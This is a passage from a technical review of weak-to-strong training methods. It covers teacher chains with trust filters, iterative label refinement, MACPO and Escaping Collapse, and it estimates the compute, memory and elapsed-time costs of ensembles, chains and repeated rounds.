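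Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the chain on chess puzzles, starting from Qwen3-0.6B and moving through larger Qwen3 models to the 14-billion-parameter one. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles. The table gives the share of test puzzles for which the student found the best move:

| Training labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, one step from 0.6B | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
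| Unfiltered chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered, one step from 0.6B | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered, one step from 8B | – | – | 46.1% |
| Filtered chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Without the filter, the chain added only one point for the largest student, but direct training had left little to gain. With the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, which solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, direct training already had a PGR of 69% for the 4-billion student, 89% for the 8-billion student and 94% for the 14-billion student. PGR rose with student size here, whereas it fell in the earlier chess experiment. The chain helped the 4-billion student most, which had the lowest direct PGR, as we would expect from Burns and colleagues' explanation.

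One likely reason such a poor teacher produced such good students is that even poor labels can teach the format of an answer. The untrained models scored zero, often because they failed to write a valid move. Once a student has learned the format, it can use its existing chess ability.

With the filter, the chain raised the largest student's score from 44.1% to 48.2%. A single filtered step from an 8-billion-parameter teacher achieved about half of that gain, reaching 46.1%.

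It is hard to tell how reliable the 2.1-point difference is. The paper's smallest scores imply a test set of about 14,600 puzzles, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points, but scores may vary by more than that between training runs. In another experiment, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 38.7% after training on 25,000 correctly labelled puzzles and 36.3% after training on 50,000. More correct labels should not make a student worse, so a two-point difference between methods could partly reflect chance. On the other hand, the filtered chain also beat the single filtered step at the two smaller sizes, by 1.5 and 2.1 points.

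### Why the filtered chain beat correct labels

The chain's final student scored 8.2 points above the same model trained on correct labels, which ought to be the ceiling. But the two models trained on different puzzles. The correct-label model trained on an ordinary sample, while the filter chose the puzzles for the others. To separate the effect of the puzzles from the effect of the labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles from the single filtered step and replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers:

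| Puzzles and labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles, correct labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, teacher's labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered puzzles, correct labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |

For the largest student, 3.7 of the 4.2 points came from the choice of puzzles. Correct labels on better-chosen puzzles give a higher score than the strong ceiling in this experiment, so it is not really a ceiling. We don't have this comparison for the chain's 48.2%, so we don't know how much of its lead over correct labels came from the choice of puzzles.

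The filter tends to select easier puzzles, which explains part of its advantage for the smaller students. But the two larger students did worse in the earlier test with an easier mix of unfiltered puzzles, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the largest student's improvement. That test would have been more convincing with correct labels, since a large student may benefit from easy puzzles only when their labels are correct.

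The teacher's own moves improved the students' scores slightly. About 4.7% of the filtered labels differed from the official answer, but the chess engine Stockfish often rated the teacher's move as stronger, so some of these "errors" were evidently good moves that the dataset did not list. Replacing all the differing labels with the official answers lowered all four students' scores, by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

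### Where the correct labels come from

Burns and colleagues' chain used correct labels only to train the first teacher. The filtered chain uses correct labels again at each step, because every new teacher has different hidden states and needs its own trust function. These correct labels add information that the first teacher's labels lack, which may be why the gains continued.

The method uses many correct labels. The filter's AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000, the same number the correct-label students trained on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also fine-tuned their weak chess teachers on 10,000 labelled puzzles so they would produce valid moves. Someone with that many correct labels could train the strong student on them directly, though in this experiment the largest student did better with the filter.

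The labels can come from a different set of questions. A filter trained on MMLU worked well on the other multiple-choice benchmarks, with an average AUC of 0.92 for the Qwen3 teacher. A filter trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance. A filter trained on questions that people can check might therefore work on harder questions in the same format, but not on a new kind of task.

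So far, the evidence for filtered chains comes from chess and one model family. The OLMo2 models would have been a harder test. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student solved 41.5% of chess puzzles after a single filtered step, compared with 54.5% after training on correct labels. A chain would therefore have had much more room to improve it. But the filter worked less well on these models, and errors might have built up along the chain.

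A single-step comparison in mathematics gives some idea of what a better teacher would add outside chess. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 26.6% on competition problems after training on filtered labels from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, and 27.9% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. But the larger teacher had solved more problems, which gave the student a larger training set. When the student was trained on correct labels instead, using sets of matching size, its score rose by the same 1.3 points. Recovery hardly changed, at 91.0% and 91.7%. The better teacher seems to have helped mainly by supplying more usable examples.

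## Repeated rounds of relabelling and retraining the same model

Label refinement keeps the same strong model throughout, whereas a chain brings in a larger model at every step. The strong model helps revise the weak labels and then trains on the revised ones. The main danger is that the strong model's mistakes become part of the training data.

### How an error confirms itself

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions ten times, and we keep an answer as a label if the model gives it at least nine times. The model might consistently give the right answer to 500 questions, consistently give the same wrong answer to 100, and vary its answers to the other 400. About 83% of the labels we keep are then right, and training on them may well improve the model's answers to the 400 uncertain questions. But training also teaches the model to repeat its 100 confident mistakes, so they pass the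 filter again in the next round. Accuracy and confidence can both rise while these mistakes become harder to correct.

The model's confidence is as high for such errors as for correct answers, so it can't be used to find them. That requires information from outside the model, such as a weak supervisor's judgement or a test that a computer program has to pass.

### One pass with weak examples in the prompt

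The rewritten pirate answers that did better than a chain on content came from a method that relabels the data only once. Somerstep and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. Have the weak model answer a set of questions.
2. Set aside some of its questions and answers as examples.
3. Put these examples in front of each remaining question and have the strong model answer it, before any fine-tuning.
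4. Fine-tune the strong model on its new answers.

The strong model learns from the examples what kind of answer to give, but it takes the facts from its own knowledge. With other weak pirate answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied to the question about Billy the Kid in pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. The outside signal here is the weak teacher's style or approach, and nothing outside the strong model checks whether the new answers are true.

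The method also helped with mathematics. Somerstep and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on weak solutions did not improve it with any of three teachers, and often made it substantially worse. Training on refined solutions improved the model on both sets. GPT-4o-mini gained little from refined solutions, though it did better with them than with the weak ones.

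To explain the method, Somerstep and colleagues treat the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as an ordinary assistant and a pirate. Reading the examples shifts the mixture towards the concept that best explains them. In a simplified regression version, the student's expected error is at most a constant times

d·σ²/n + Σₖ (αₖ/α*)·exp(−ρ·m)

Here d is the number of input features, σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers, n is the number of refined labels and m is the number of examples in the prompt. The sum covers the wrong concepts, and αₖ/α* is how common each one was at the start compared with the right concept. The constant ρ is smaller for weaker teachers.

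More refined labels shrink only the first term. The second term shrinks with more examples in the prompt. If there is one wrong concept, as common as the right one, and ρ is 0.1, the second term is 0.37 with ten examples and 0.007 with 50. The proof assumes that the weak teacher's answers aren't biased towards any wrong concept. If they resembled a wrong concept more than the right one, adding examples would make the result worse.

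### A weak judge decides which labels change

Checking an answer is often easier than writing one, so a weak supervisor may be able to choose between two answers to a question that it often gets wrong itself. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use such choices to improve the labels over several rounds:

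1. Split the weakly labelled questions into two halves and fine-tune a copy of the strong model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. Have the weak supervisor compare each new answer with the existing label.
4. Replace the label if the supervisor picks the new answer. Change at most 15% of the labels in a round, giving priority to the supervisor's most confident choices.
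5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on all the labels, then return to step 1.

The data is split because a model trained on a wrong label tends to repeat it. The split works for one-off mistakes, but a mistake that follows a pattern will appear in both halves, and both copies can learn it. Starting afresh in step 5 means errors can carry over only through the labels, not through the model's weights.

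The outside signal is the weak supervisor's choice between two answers. In the simulations, the supervisor was a small model trained to pick correct answers over poorer ones. It started from the same pretrained model as the weak teacher, so it may have made some of the same mistakes.

Ye and colleagues compared this method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same kind of comparisons to train the model itself instead of changing its labels. They also tried versions of DPO designed to tolerate wrong comparisons, of which conservative DPO had the highest final score. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when a model with two billion parameters supervised one with seven billion:

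| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |

Refinement gained 0.9 points in the second round and 1.1 in the third, then lost 0.6 in the fourth. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the changes between rounds are uncertain. The 3.9-point lead over DPO after three rounds is less likely to be due to chance.

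When the comparisons are unreliable, DPO's penalty for moving the model away from its starting point seems hard to set. A weak penalty lets the model learn to give answers the judge wrongly prefers, while a strong one keeps it from changing enough to unlearn what the weak labels taught it. Versions of DPO designed to tolerate wrong comparisons helped little, and Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the judge's mistakes are systematic instead of random.

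Ye and colleagues argue that the labels improve if the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answers are right at least as often as the labels. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, only the new answer is right on 20 and only the label is right on 10. A judge that is right 60% of the time then makes 12 good replacements and 4 bad ones. If instead only the new answer is right on 10 and only the label is right on 20, the same judge makes 6 good replacements and 8 bad ones. As the labels improve, there are fewer wrong labels to correct and more correct ones to replace by mistake, which may be one reason the gains level off.

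When Ye and colleagues removed the judge and replaced 15% of the labels in each round without any comparison, performance fell on all three of their tasks (mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following). They suspect model collapse, in which models get worse through repeated training on unchecked model output. The 15% limit seems to matter less than the judge. A limit of 5% improved the labels too slowly, and larger limits made the process less stable, but the results were not very sensitive to the exact choice.

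A smaller study used people as the weak supervisors. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute to make each comparison. One worker explained "random forest" as a kind of woodland, and a later comparison replaced this with a description of the machine-learning method. Over two rounds, refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter model quickly and steadily, while with DPO the model improved slowly or levelled off.

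In both rounds, workers chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of questions, though less often in the second round. Perhaps the model's answers were no longer clearly better, or had become harder to judge in a minute. The study is encouraging, but limiting workers' time is different from giving them a task they can't do. Their comparisons also seem to have been fairly reliable, since the results looked most like the simulations with a reliable judge.

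### Starting from random labels

Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, remove the weak teacher altogether. Their method starts from labels that carry almost no information:

1. Write a few examples with random labels, or with invalid reasoning if the task is mathematics.
2. Put the examples in the prompt and have the model answer a set of training questions.
3. Measure the model's confidence in each answer. For classification, this is the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics, it is the share of sampled solutions that reach the most common answer.
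4. Use the most confident answers as the examples for the next round.

The main experiments ran for four rounds and changed only the prompt, not the model. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K with three kinds of starting example:

| Reasoning in the starting examples | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the wrong order | 25.9% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 46.6% | 51.8% |
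| Relevant, but wrong steps and answer | 38.1% | 46.0% | 51.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.8% |

With jumbled steps, the first round added 20.8 points and the second added 4.3. Most of the first gain only undid the damage from the bad examples, because the model scored 44.3% with no examples. Accuracy after four rounds was about 7 points above that score, compared with 11 points for correct examples, which gave 55.0%. Accuracy showed no clear trend after the second round, and it levelled off again when Liu and colleagues extended their runs to nine rounds.

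The third row looks like an extreme case of self-confirmation. The model did badly with irrelevant examples, chose its next examples from its own answers, and never recovered. A milder form of the failure appeared on GoEmotions, a task with 28 emotion labels. The model's confidence in the chosen examples rose steadily, but after some rounds their accuracy fluctuated or fell.

Someone specifies the possible labels or writes relevant examples at the start, and after that the model is checked only against itself. This still works well where right answers tend to agree and wrong ones vary. Across 17 classification tasks with eight examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had an average F1 score of 63.2 with the method and 56.6 with correctly labelled examples.

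Neither score in that comparison involved training on correct labels, so it doesn't show that the method beat the strong ceiling. The method could also choose its eight examples from a large set, while the correct ones were a random sample. On mathematics, Mistral 7B averaged 49.0% over two datasets with the method and 53.4% with correct examples. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own filtered labels, and its accuracy improved over the rounds. All these versions need questions with one definite answer, because otherwise there is no simple way to measure agreement.

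### Weak teachers that learn from their student

The weak teachers can also improve between rounds. Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, have a student with 70 billion parameters and three teachers with seven or eight billion train one another to be helpful and harmless. They first train the teachers on good answers written or approved by people, and the student on the teachers' answers. They also train a separate "negative" version of each model to give bad answers. Each round then has four steps:

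1. Have every teacher answer each question, and keep the answer that the student finds most probable.
2. Have the negative version of the student write a bad answer.
3. Train the student to prefer the teacher's answer to the bad one.
4. Train each teacher in the same way, using the student's answer as the good one and its own negative version's answer as the bad one.

A separate reward model gave the student an average score of 49.4 across three datasets after ordinary training on weak labels. Three rounds of MACPO raised this average to 59.5, 67.4 and 67.9, so the third round added only 0.5 points. With a method in which the student judged its own answers, the average rose from 55.0 after the first round to 56.6 after the second, then fell to 55.6 after the third.

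Each model gets its outside signal from the other models' answers. Variety among the teachers matters, as it does in an ensemble. With only one teacher, the student got worse after the second round on all the datasets, but with three it kept improving. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the teachers' answers with the student's own, its performance also began to fall in the second round. The student also scored lower when the teachers were kept fixed, which suggests that improved teachers provide better labels in later rounds.

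Some of the first-round gain may have little to do with mutual teaching, because the student trained on weak labels saw only good answers, while MACPO also used examples of bad behaviour that people had identified. Those examples may also explain why preference training worked here but failed in Ye and colleagues' experiments. An answer from a model trained to behave badly is nearly always the worse of the two, so few pairs rank the worse answer higher.

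People also preferred MACPO, which matters because a reward model's scores can rise without the answers getting better. They chose MACPO's answers over the self-judging method's in 56% to 80% of comparisons, and the self-judging method's in 11% to 19%. The remaining risk is that in step 1 the student chooses the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability, so it may pass over a teacher that could correct it.

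### How little outside help can be enough

*Escaping Collapse* gives conditions under which repeated rounds remove nearly all the error on a set of prompts, even with a very poor labeller. The labeller only has to give good answers to a fraction β of any set of prompts it receives. If β is 0.1, up to 90% of its answers can be wrong. Each round has four steps:

1. Have the model answer every prompt k times.
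2. Check the answers and add good ones to the training data.
3. Send the prompts on which all k attempts failed to the weak labeller. Add its answers unchecked, with a small fixed total weight.
4. Train the model on all the data collected so far.

In each round, the labeller answers at least a fraction β of the failed prompts well. The model learns to give those good answers some of the time, and with enough attempts it produces them again. The check in step 2 then recognises them, and they gain weight in the training data. The set of failed prompts therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β per round. After t rounds, the share left is at most

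(1 − β)ᵗ ≤ exp(−β·t)

Setting this equal to a target error ε gives t = ln(1/ε)/β. In classical boosting, such as AdaBoost, the number of rounds grows as ln(1/ε)/β² instead. For an edge of 0.1 and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 46 rounds (4.6/0.1) and the second gives about 460 (4.6/0.01).

Constant factors narrow the gap in the number of rounds. If the total weight of the weak answers equals the target error, the full theorem requires about 74 rounds, while AdaBoost's standard bound of exp(−2Tγ²) requires about 230. The theorem also needs about 175 attempts at each prompt per round for a set of 7,000 prompts. The two edges also measure different things, since an edge of 0.1 requires a boosted model to be right on 60% of its weighted yes-or-no examples but a labeller to be right on only 10% of its prompts.

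The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the quality check never misjudges the model's answers, the model can reproduce its training data exactly, and the labeller keeps succeeding on a fraction β of whatever prompts remain. The third is hard for a weak supervisor to satisfy. If it can never answer some prompts, and the model doesn't solve them by itself, they will eventually be the only ones left and β will be zero. *Escaping Collapse* suggests that people might keep β above zero by correcting the improved model's nearly right answers, which is easier than writing answers from scratch.

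The accompanying experiments trained Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. These are the scores on new problems:

| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| The model's answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| The model's correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers, plus weak answers to random prompts | 42.0% | 33.4% |
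| Correct answers, plus weak answers to failed prompts | 44.6% | 32.8% |

Checking the answers made the largest difference on both tasks. Weak answers helped more on GSM8K than on MBPP, and focusing them on failed prompts added another 2.6 points on GSM8K. On MBPP, which had only 374 training problems, weak answers added about a point, and focusing them on failed prompts gave no benefit.

The labeller in these experiments was not very weak, because the researchers used the correct solutions to select its output. It was another copy of Gemma 2 2B, and if it answered a problem correctly at least once, only its correct answers to that problem went into the training data. In a harsher version, half the labeller's answers were wrong, and the student still scored 43.8% on GSM8K. The experiments therefore support spending extra attempts on hard problems when the results can be checked reliably,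 but they don't test a labeller that is wrong 90% of the time.

### Error that more data cannot remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reach a less hopeful result. They prove that training on weak labels and label refinement both leave some error however many labels there are. Their analysis extends the earlier mixture model and assumes the following:

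- The strong model's answers come from a mixture of hidden concepts.
- Ideal training would change only how often it uses each concept, not how well it answers within one.
- The weak teacher uses the concepts in the right proportions, but its answers within each concept are worse.
- There are no correct labels for the target task, and nobody can observe the concepts.

Training on weak labels cannot remove both the student's original bias and its teacher's, so it fails for much the same reason as it does in a chain of models.

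Refinement fails because the strong model can misread the examples. Say the right persona is always the pirate, but after reading the weak examples, the model answers as a pirate only 90% of the time. A tenth of the refined labels are then in the wrong style. Producing ten times as many labels leaves this share unchanged, and a student that learns the labels perfectly will use the wrong style a tenth of the time. In general,

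Share of concept k in the refined labels = Σⱼ (right share of j) × (chance that the model infers k when j is right)

This fits the bound from the 2024 paper, where more refined labels never shrink the second term. Longer prompts do shrink it, but only because the paper assumes that the weak teacher does not favour a wrong concept. The 2025 paper drops that assumption.

There is a procedure that avoids the leftover error in theory:

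1. Estimate from the strong model's ordinary outputs how it answers under each concept.
2. Estimate from the weak labels how often each concept should appear, and how the weak teacher answers under it.
3. Match each of the weak teacher's concepts to the most similar one in the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's way of answering with the proportions from the weak labels.

The weak labels then determine only which concepts to use, so the teacher's poor answers do no harm. The matching works only if each weak concept resembles its proper counterpart more than any other. The first two steps also require fitting a complete statistical mixture to the models' outputs, which is not feasible for a task such as mathematical reasoning. The 2025 paper presents the procedure as an ideal for comparison.

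A crude version did work for the persona task. Somerstep and colleagues clustered the strong model's outputs and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the cluster closest to the weak answers. GPT-4o-mini learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas refinement kept the accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. This was an easy case, since the starting outputs mixed one desirable and one undesirable persona.

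On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned nothing useful from weak solutions. Refined solutions helped, but less than solutions from a capable language model. This gap is consistent with the theorem but isn't strong evidence for it, because the capable model may have written better solutions than GPT-3.5 Turbo could. If so, even choosing the right concept every time would not close the gap.

### Why the two results are compatible

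*Escaping Collapse* assumes a perfect check on the strong model's answers and new outside labels in every round. The 2025 limits apply when there is no such check and the only information about the target task comes from a fixed source of weak labels. In the pirate example, a perfect check would reject the 10% of labels that are in the wrong style, and a student trained on the rest would always answer as a pirate. Without its check, the procedure in *Escaping Collapse* cannot distinguish a good answer from the labeller's many bad ones.

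Iterative label refinement falls between these two cases, and neither theorem covers it, because its judge provides new information in each round but makes mistakes. If the mistakes are random, comparing a label with new proposals over several rounds gives the judge more chances to correct an error. If the judge consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, more rounds give the model more chances to produce that answer, which the judge will then keep.

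## The compute and memory that extra teachers and rounds require

Training the student two more times usually takes far more compute than training four more small teachers, because the student is the largest model involved. We therefore have to compare the methods by counting operations instead of models or rounds.

### Counting operations

When a language model reads or generates a token, nearly every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies how best to train one model on another's outputs, counts training as three forward passes, or about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one pass, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about as much computation as two more. These figures leave out most of the computation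 used to compare tokens with one another, which matters mainly for very long texts.

The same paper divides the total into teacher training, labelling and student training. For one weak teacher and one round, this gives

Total operations = 6·W·T₁ + 2·W·T₂ + 6·S·T₃

W is the number of parameters in the teacher, and S is the number in the student. T₁ is the number of tokens the teacher trains on, T₂ is the number it reads and writes while labelling, and T₃ is the number the student trains on.

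An ensemble multiplies the first two terms by the number of teachers. A chain adds a training run and a labelling run for each intermediate model. Repeated rounds multiply the third term and add labelling by the student, which takes 2·S compute per token instead of 2·W.

The formula assumes that all the pretrained models already exist. This matters most for chains, because pretraining the intermediate models would take far more compute than fine-tuning them.

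### A small teacher and a large student

The table gives the number of operations per token, in billions, when a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters supervises a student with 14 billion. I assume that every stage uses the same number of tokens. Teacher training includes the training of any model that goes on to teach another.

| Method | Teacher training | Labelling | Student training | Total | Relative cost |
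|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, one round | 3.6 | 1.2 | 84 | 88.8 | 1.0 |
| Five teachers | 18 | 6 | 84 | 108 | 1.2 |
| Chain through 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 85.8 | 28.6 | 84 | 198.4 | 2.2 |
| Three rounds, with the student relabelling in between | 3.6 | 57.2 | 252 | 312.8 | 3.5 |
| Five teachers, with a separate student for each | 18 | 6 | 420 | 444 | 5.0 |

These totals are calculated from the formula, not measured in any experiment. Each extra teacher adds 5% to the basic method's compute, because it has less than a twentieth of the student's parameters. In the chain, more than half of the extra compute comes from training the 8-billion-parameter model and labelling with it. Without that model, the chain would use 1.5 times as much compute as the basic method.

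Iterative label refinement uses a weak judge to decide which labels to replace, and it fits within the compute budget for three rounds. Each refinement trains two copies of the student on half the data each, which together use as much compute as one full run. Two refinements and a final training run therefore also use 3.5 times the compute of the basic method, plus a small amount for the judge. Training a full student after every refinement to track progress would use more.

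The last row is stacking, which fits a mixture of those separate students. It uses the same five teachers as the ensemble but needs about four times as much compute, because it multiplies the largest term in the compute total.

### Teachers closer to the student's size

Extra teachers add little compute only if they are much smaller than the student. For equal numbers of tokens, training a teacher with W parameters and labelling with it takes 8·W operations per token, and training a student with S parameters takes 6·S. A teacher with three-quarters of the student's parameters therefore requires as much compute as the student.

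Agrawal and colleagues' main experiments used 3-billion-parameter teachers and a 7-billion-parameter student. In the same units, one teacher and one round would require 18 + 6 + 42 = 66 of compute. Five teachers would require 90 + 30 + 42 = 162, or about 2.5 times as much.

This calculation leaves out two parts of their boosting method, EnsemW2S. First, the method measures the pretrained model's errors and then each expert's errors on the labelled data. These six extra passes add 36 and raise the ratio to 3.0. Second, the student also trains on the experts' correctly labelled questions. If these contain as many tokens as the newly labelled ones, student training takes 84 instead of 42, whether there is one expert or five, and the ratio falls to 2.2.

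### What the budgets leave out

Models often train on the same data several times but label it only once. For example, Agrawal and colleagues used five epochs in their experiments with Pythia. If every model trains for five epochs, the relative compute for three rounds in the first example falls from 3.5 to 3.0, and for the chain from 2.2 to 2.0.

Sampling several answers per question increases the compute required. If the 14-billion-parameter student writes ten answers to each question whenever it relabels, the three rounds take about 9 times as much compute as the basic method, instead of 3.5 times. If the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher does the same in a single round, the total rises by only 12%. These figures are slightly too high for long questions, because a model can process a question once and reuse the result for every answer.

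Checking sampled answers also adds computation: Saad-Falcon and Juravsky's *Beyond Strict Verification* cites work in which modest gains from checking required 10 to 128 times as much computation per question. Their own method, Weaver, combines many imperfect models to pick the best of several answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the curves fitted to Weaver's accuracy level off as the number of sampled answers grows, while the computation needed to sample and check them keeps rising.

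Answer length affects compute most when the student learns by reinforcement learning. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the students learned through GRPO, in which a model writes a group of answers to each problem and learns from how their scores compare. With eight answers per problem, each token of answer length would take 16 operations per parameter to write and 48 to train on. Together, that is more than ten times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning on one answer of the same length, so a few small teachers would add relatively little.

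Searching for good training settings can also take more compute than an ensemble. Trying three learning rates for the 14-billion-parameter student would raise the basic method's compute to 2.9 times the original amount. This doesn't favour either method if both get the same search, but a method with more settings to tune will tend to need a larger search.

Filtering has a hidden cost too, because the teacher has to label examples that the student never uses. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the cost of their trust filter, up to constant factors, as

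C_teacher × (L + U) + C_filter × (e·L + U)

L is the number of questions with known answers, U is the number of new questions, and e is the number of times the filter trains on the questions with known answers. C_teacher and C_filter are the compute needed to process one question with the teacher and with the filter. The teacher uses most of the compute because the filter is a small network that reads hidden states saved during labelling.

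A stricter filter requires a larger U relative to the student's training set. In one setting that Uzunoğlu and colleagues show, meant to keep the error rate of the selected labels below 10%, the filter retained 16.1% of the labels. At that rate, a teacher has to label about 6.2 questions for every one the student trains on. With the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, this adds 7% to the basic compute requirement. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher in the last link of the chain, labelling would take 99 units of compute and training the student only 84.

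When people are the weak supervisors, their time replaces the teacher's computation. The time limits in Ye and colleagues' study with people imply 17 to 33 hours for writing the 1,000 answers, and up to another 17 hours per round if workers compared each label with a new proposal. A second round that needs little computation could still take many hours of human work.

### Memory

In 16-bit form, each parameter takes two bytes, so a teacher with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 GB and five such teachers need about 30 GB. Each model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

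Whether all five teachers have to be in memory at once depends on how their answers are combined. If the method takes a vote on whole answers or averages probabilities over a fixed set of options, each teacher can label every question and save its output before the next one loads. But EnsemW2S combines the teachers' outputs after every token, so running them in turn would mean swapping models in and out of memory for each token, which would be extremely slow.

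Even so, five teachers may not raise the peak memory of the whole procedure, because training takes much more memory than labelling. A common setup for full fine-tuning stores about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the optimiser's two running averages. The student with 7 billion parameters would then need about 112 GB, compared with 30 GB for labelling with the five teachers. The ensemble's memory matters more to someone who labels on a small machine and trains elsewhere, because a 24 GB graphics card can hold one of these teachers but not all five at once.

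### Elapsed time

Two methods that use the same total compute can take very different amounts of time, because independent teachers can train at the same time on separate machines, while boosted teachers have to train one after another.

In the example with 3-billion-parameter teachers, suppose every model gets the same amount of hardware and runs at the same speed. With five independent teachers working in parallel, the procedure takes no longer than with one, although it uses 2.5 times as much computation. With five boosted teachers that train in turn but label in parallel, it takes (90 + 6 + 42)/66, or about 2.1 times as long as with one teacher, not counting the time to measure the teachers' errors.

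Agrawal and colleagues' own analysis of resource use is consistent with this, but it includes no measured hours. They note that training time grows in proportion to the number of experts. Focusing on a few difficult tokens does not shorten a run, because the expert still has to process the rest of each answer. Labelling with more experts takes proportionally more hardware if they run in parallel, or proportionally more time if they run in turn.

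Agrawal and colleagues suggest that using existing weak models could avoid some of the sequential training, which would save time but give up the benefit of boosting. They add that their method needs no separate judge model or additional labelled data. They chose multiple-choice datasets with short outputs partly because of the compute needed to generate text with several models, so the experiments give little idea of how practical the method is for long answers.

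Chains are also sequential. In the first example, the chain would take 2.2 times as long as the basic method on the same hardware, and three plain rounds would take 3.5 times as long. Iterative label refinement could be faster with enough machines to train the two half-data copies at once and have them relabel in parallel. Two refinements and a final run would then take about 2.3 times as long as the basic method, excluding the judge, but would use as much total computation as three plain rounds.

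These estimates probably understate the time spent on labelling. A model can process many input tokens at once but generates its output one token at a time, so generation usually runs at far fewer operations per second than training.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Several teachers can share one pretrained model if each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. If each adapter has 1% as many weights as a 3-billion-parameter model, five teachers need about 6.3 GB of memory, instead of 30 GB for five separate models. Adapters also save memory during training, because the optimiser stores data only for the extra weights.

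The saving in computation is smaller. The backward pass normally calculates how the error depends on each layer's output and how it depends on each weight, and the two calculations take a similar number of operations. An adapter avoids most of the second, which reduces training from about 6 operations per parameter to about 4. Labelling still requires a separate pass for each adapter, because each one changes the model's internal states. If every model in the first example used adapters, using five teachers would still take about 1.2 times as much computation as using one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their students with adapters on multiple-choice questions and chess. The drawback of using adapters for teachers is that copies of one model share more errors.

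Saving the weak labels lets developers reuse them for several students or training settings. The formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* leaves out the labelling compute when enough students use the stored outputs. Full probability distributions can take up a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the distributions for ten million tokens would take up a terabyte, compared with about 40 MB for the tokens themselves. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens avoids most of this. Saved labels are less useful in methods such as MACPO, where the teachers change between rounds and have to label the questions again.

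Researchers can also train a single smaller model to imitate an ensemble. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky did this with Weaver, which in their experiments used 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters each. The smaller model had 400 million parameters and used 99.97% less computation to check an answer. The formula gives a saving of that size if the original models averaged about 40 billion parameters.

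The replacement kept nearly all of Weaver's performance, but the paper is inconsistent about the exact amount. It gives 98.7% as the share of accuracy retained in one place and as the share of accuracy gains retained in another, while a figure caption gives 98.2% for the gains. This result is for choosing the best of several answers. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky also used the small model's scores to make preference pairs and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on them, but the training was unsuccessful. They found that the pairs contained some useful signal but were very noisy.

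In weak-to-strong training, replacing an ensemble of teachers with a single model saves compute only if there are many more questions to label. Suppose an ensemble of five 3-billion-parameter teachers uses 30 units of compute to label a batch, and training a single 3-billion-parameter model on those labels uses 18. The single model can label another batch with 6 units instead of 30, so it has to label at least three-quarters of another batch to save as much compute as its training used. If the student needs only the first batch, training the extra model wastes compute, because the student already learns directly from the ensemble's labels.

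### Measured GPU hours

There are few published measurements of the extra compute and memory. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) gives training times for a method called ConG, which uses two versions of a weak model, from before and after preference training. ConG writes each answer by favouring tokens that preference training made more likely. The student first trains on these answers, a stage called ConG-S, and then learns through DPO to prefer them to its own.

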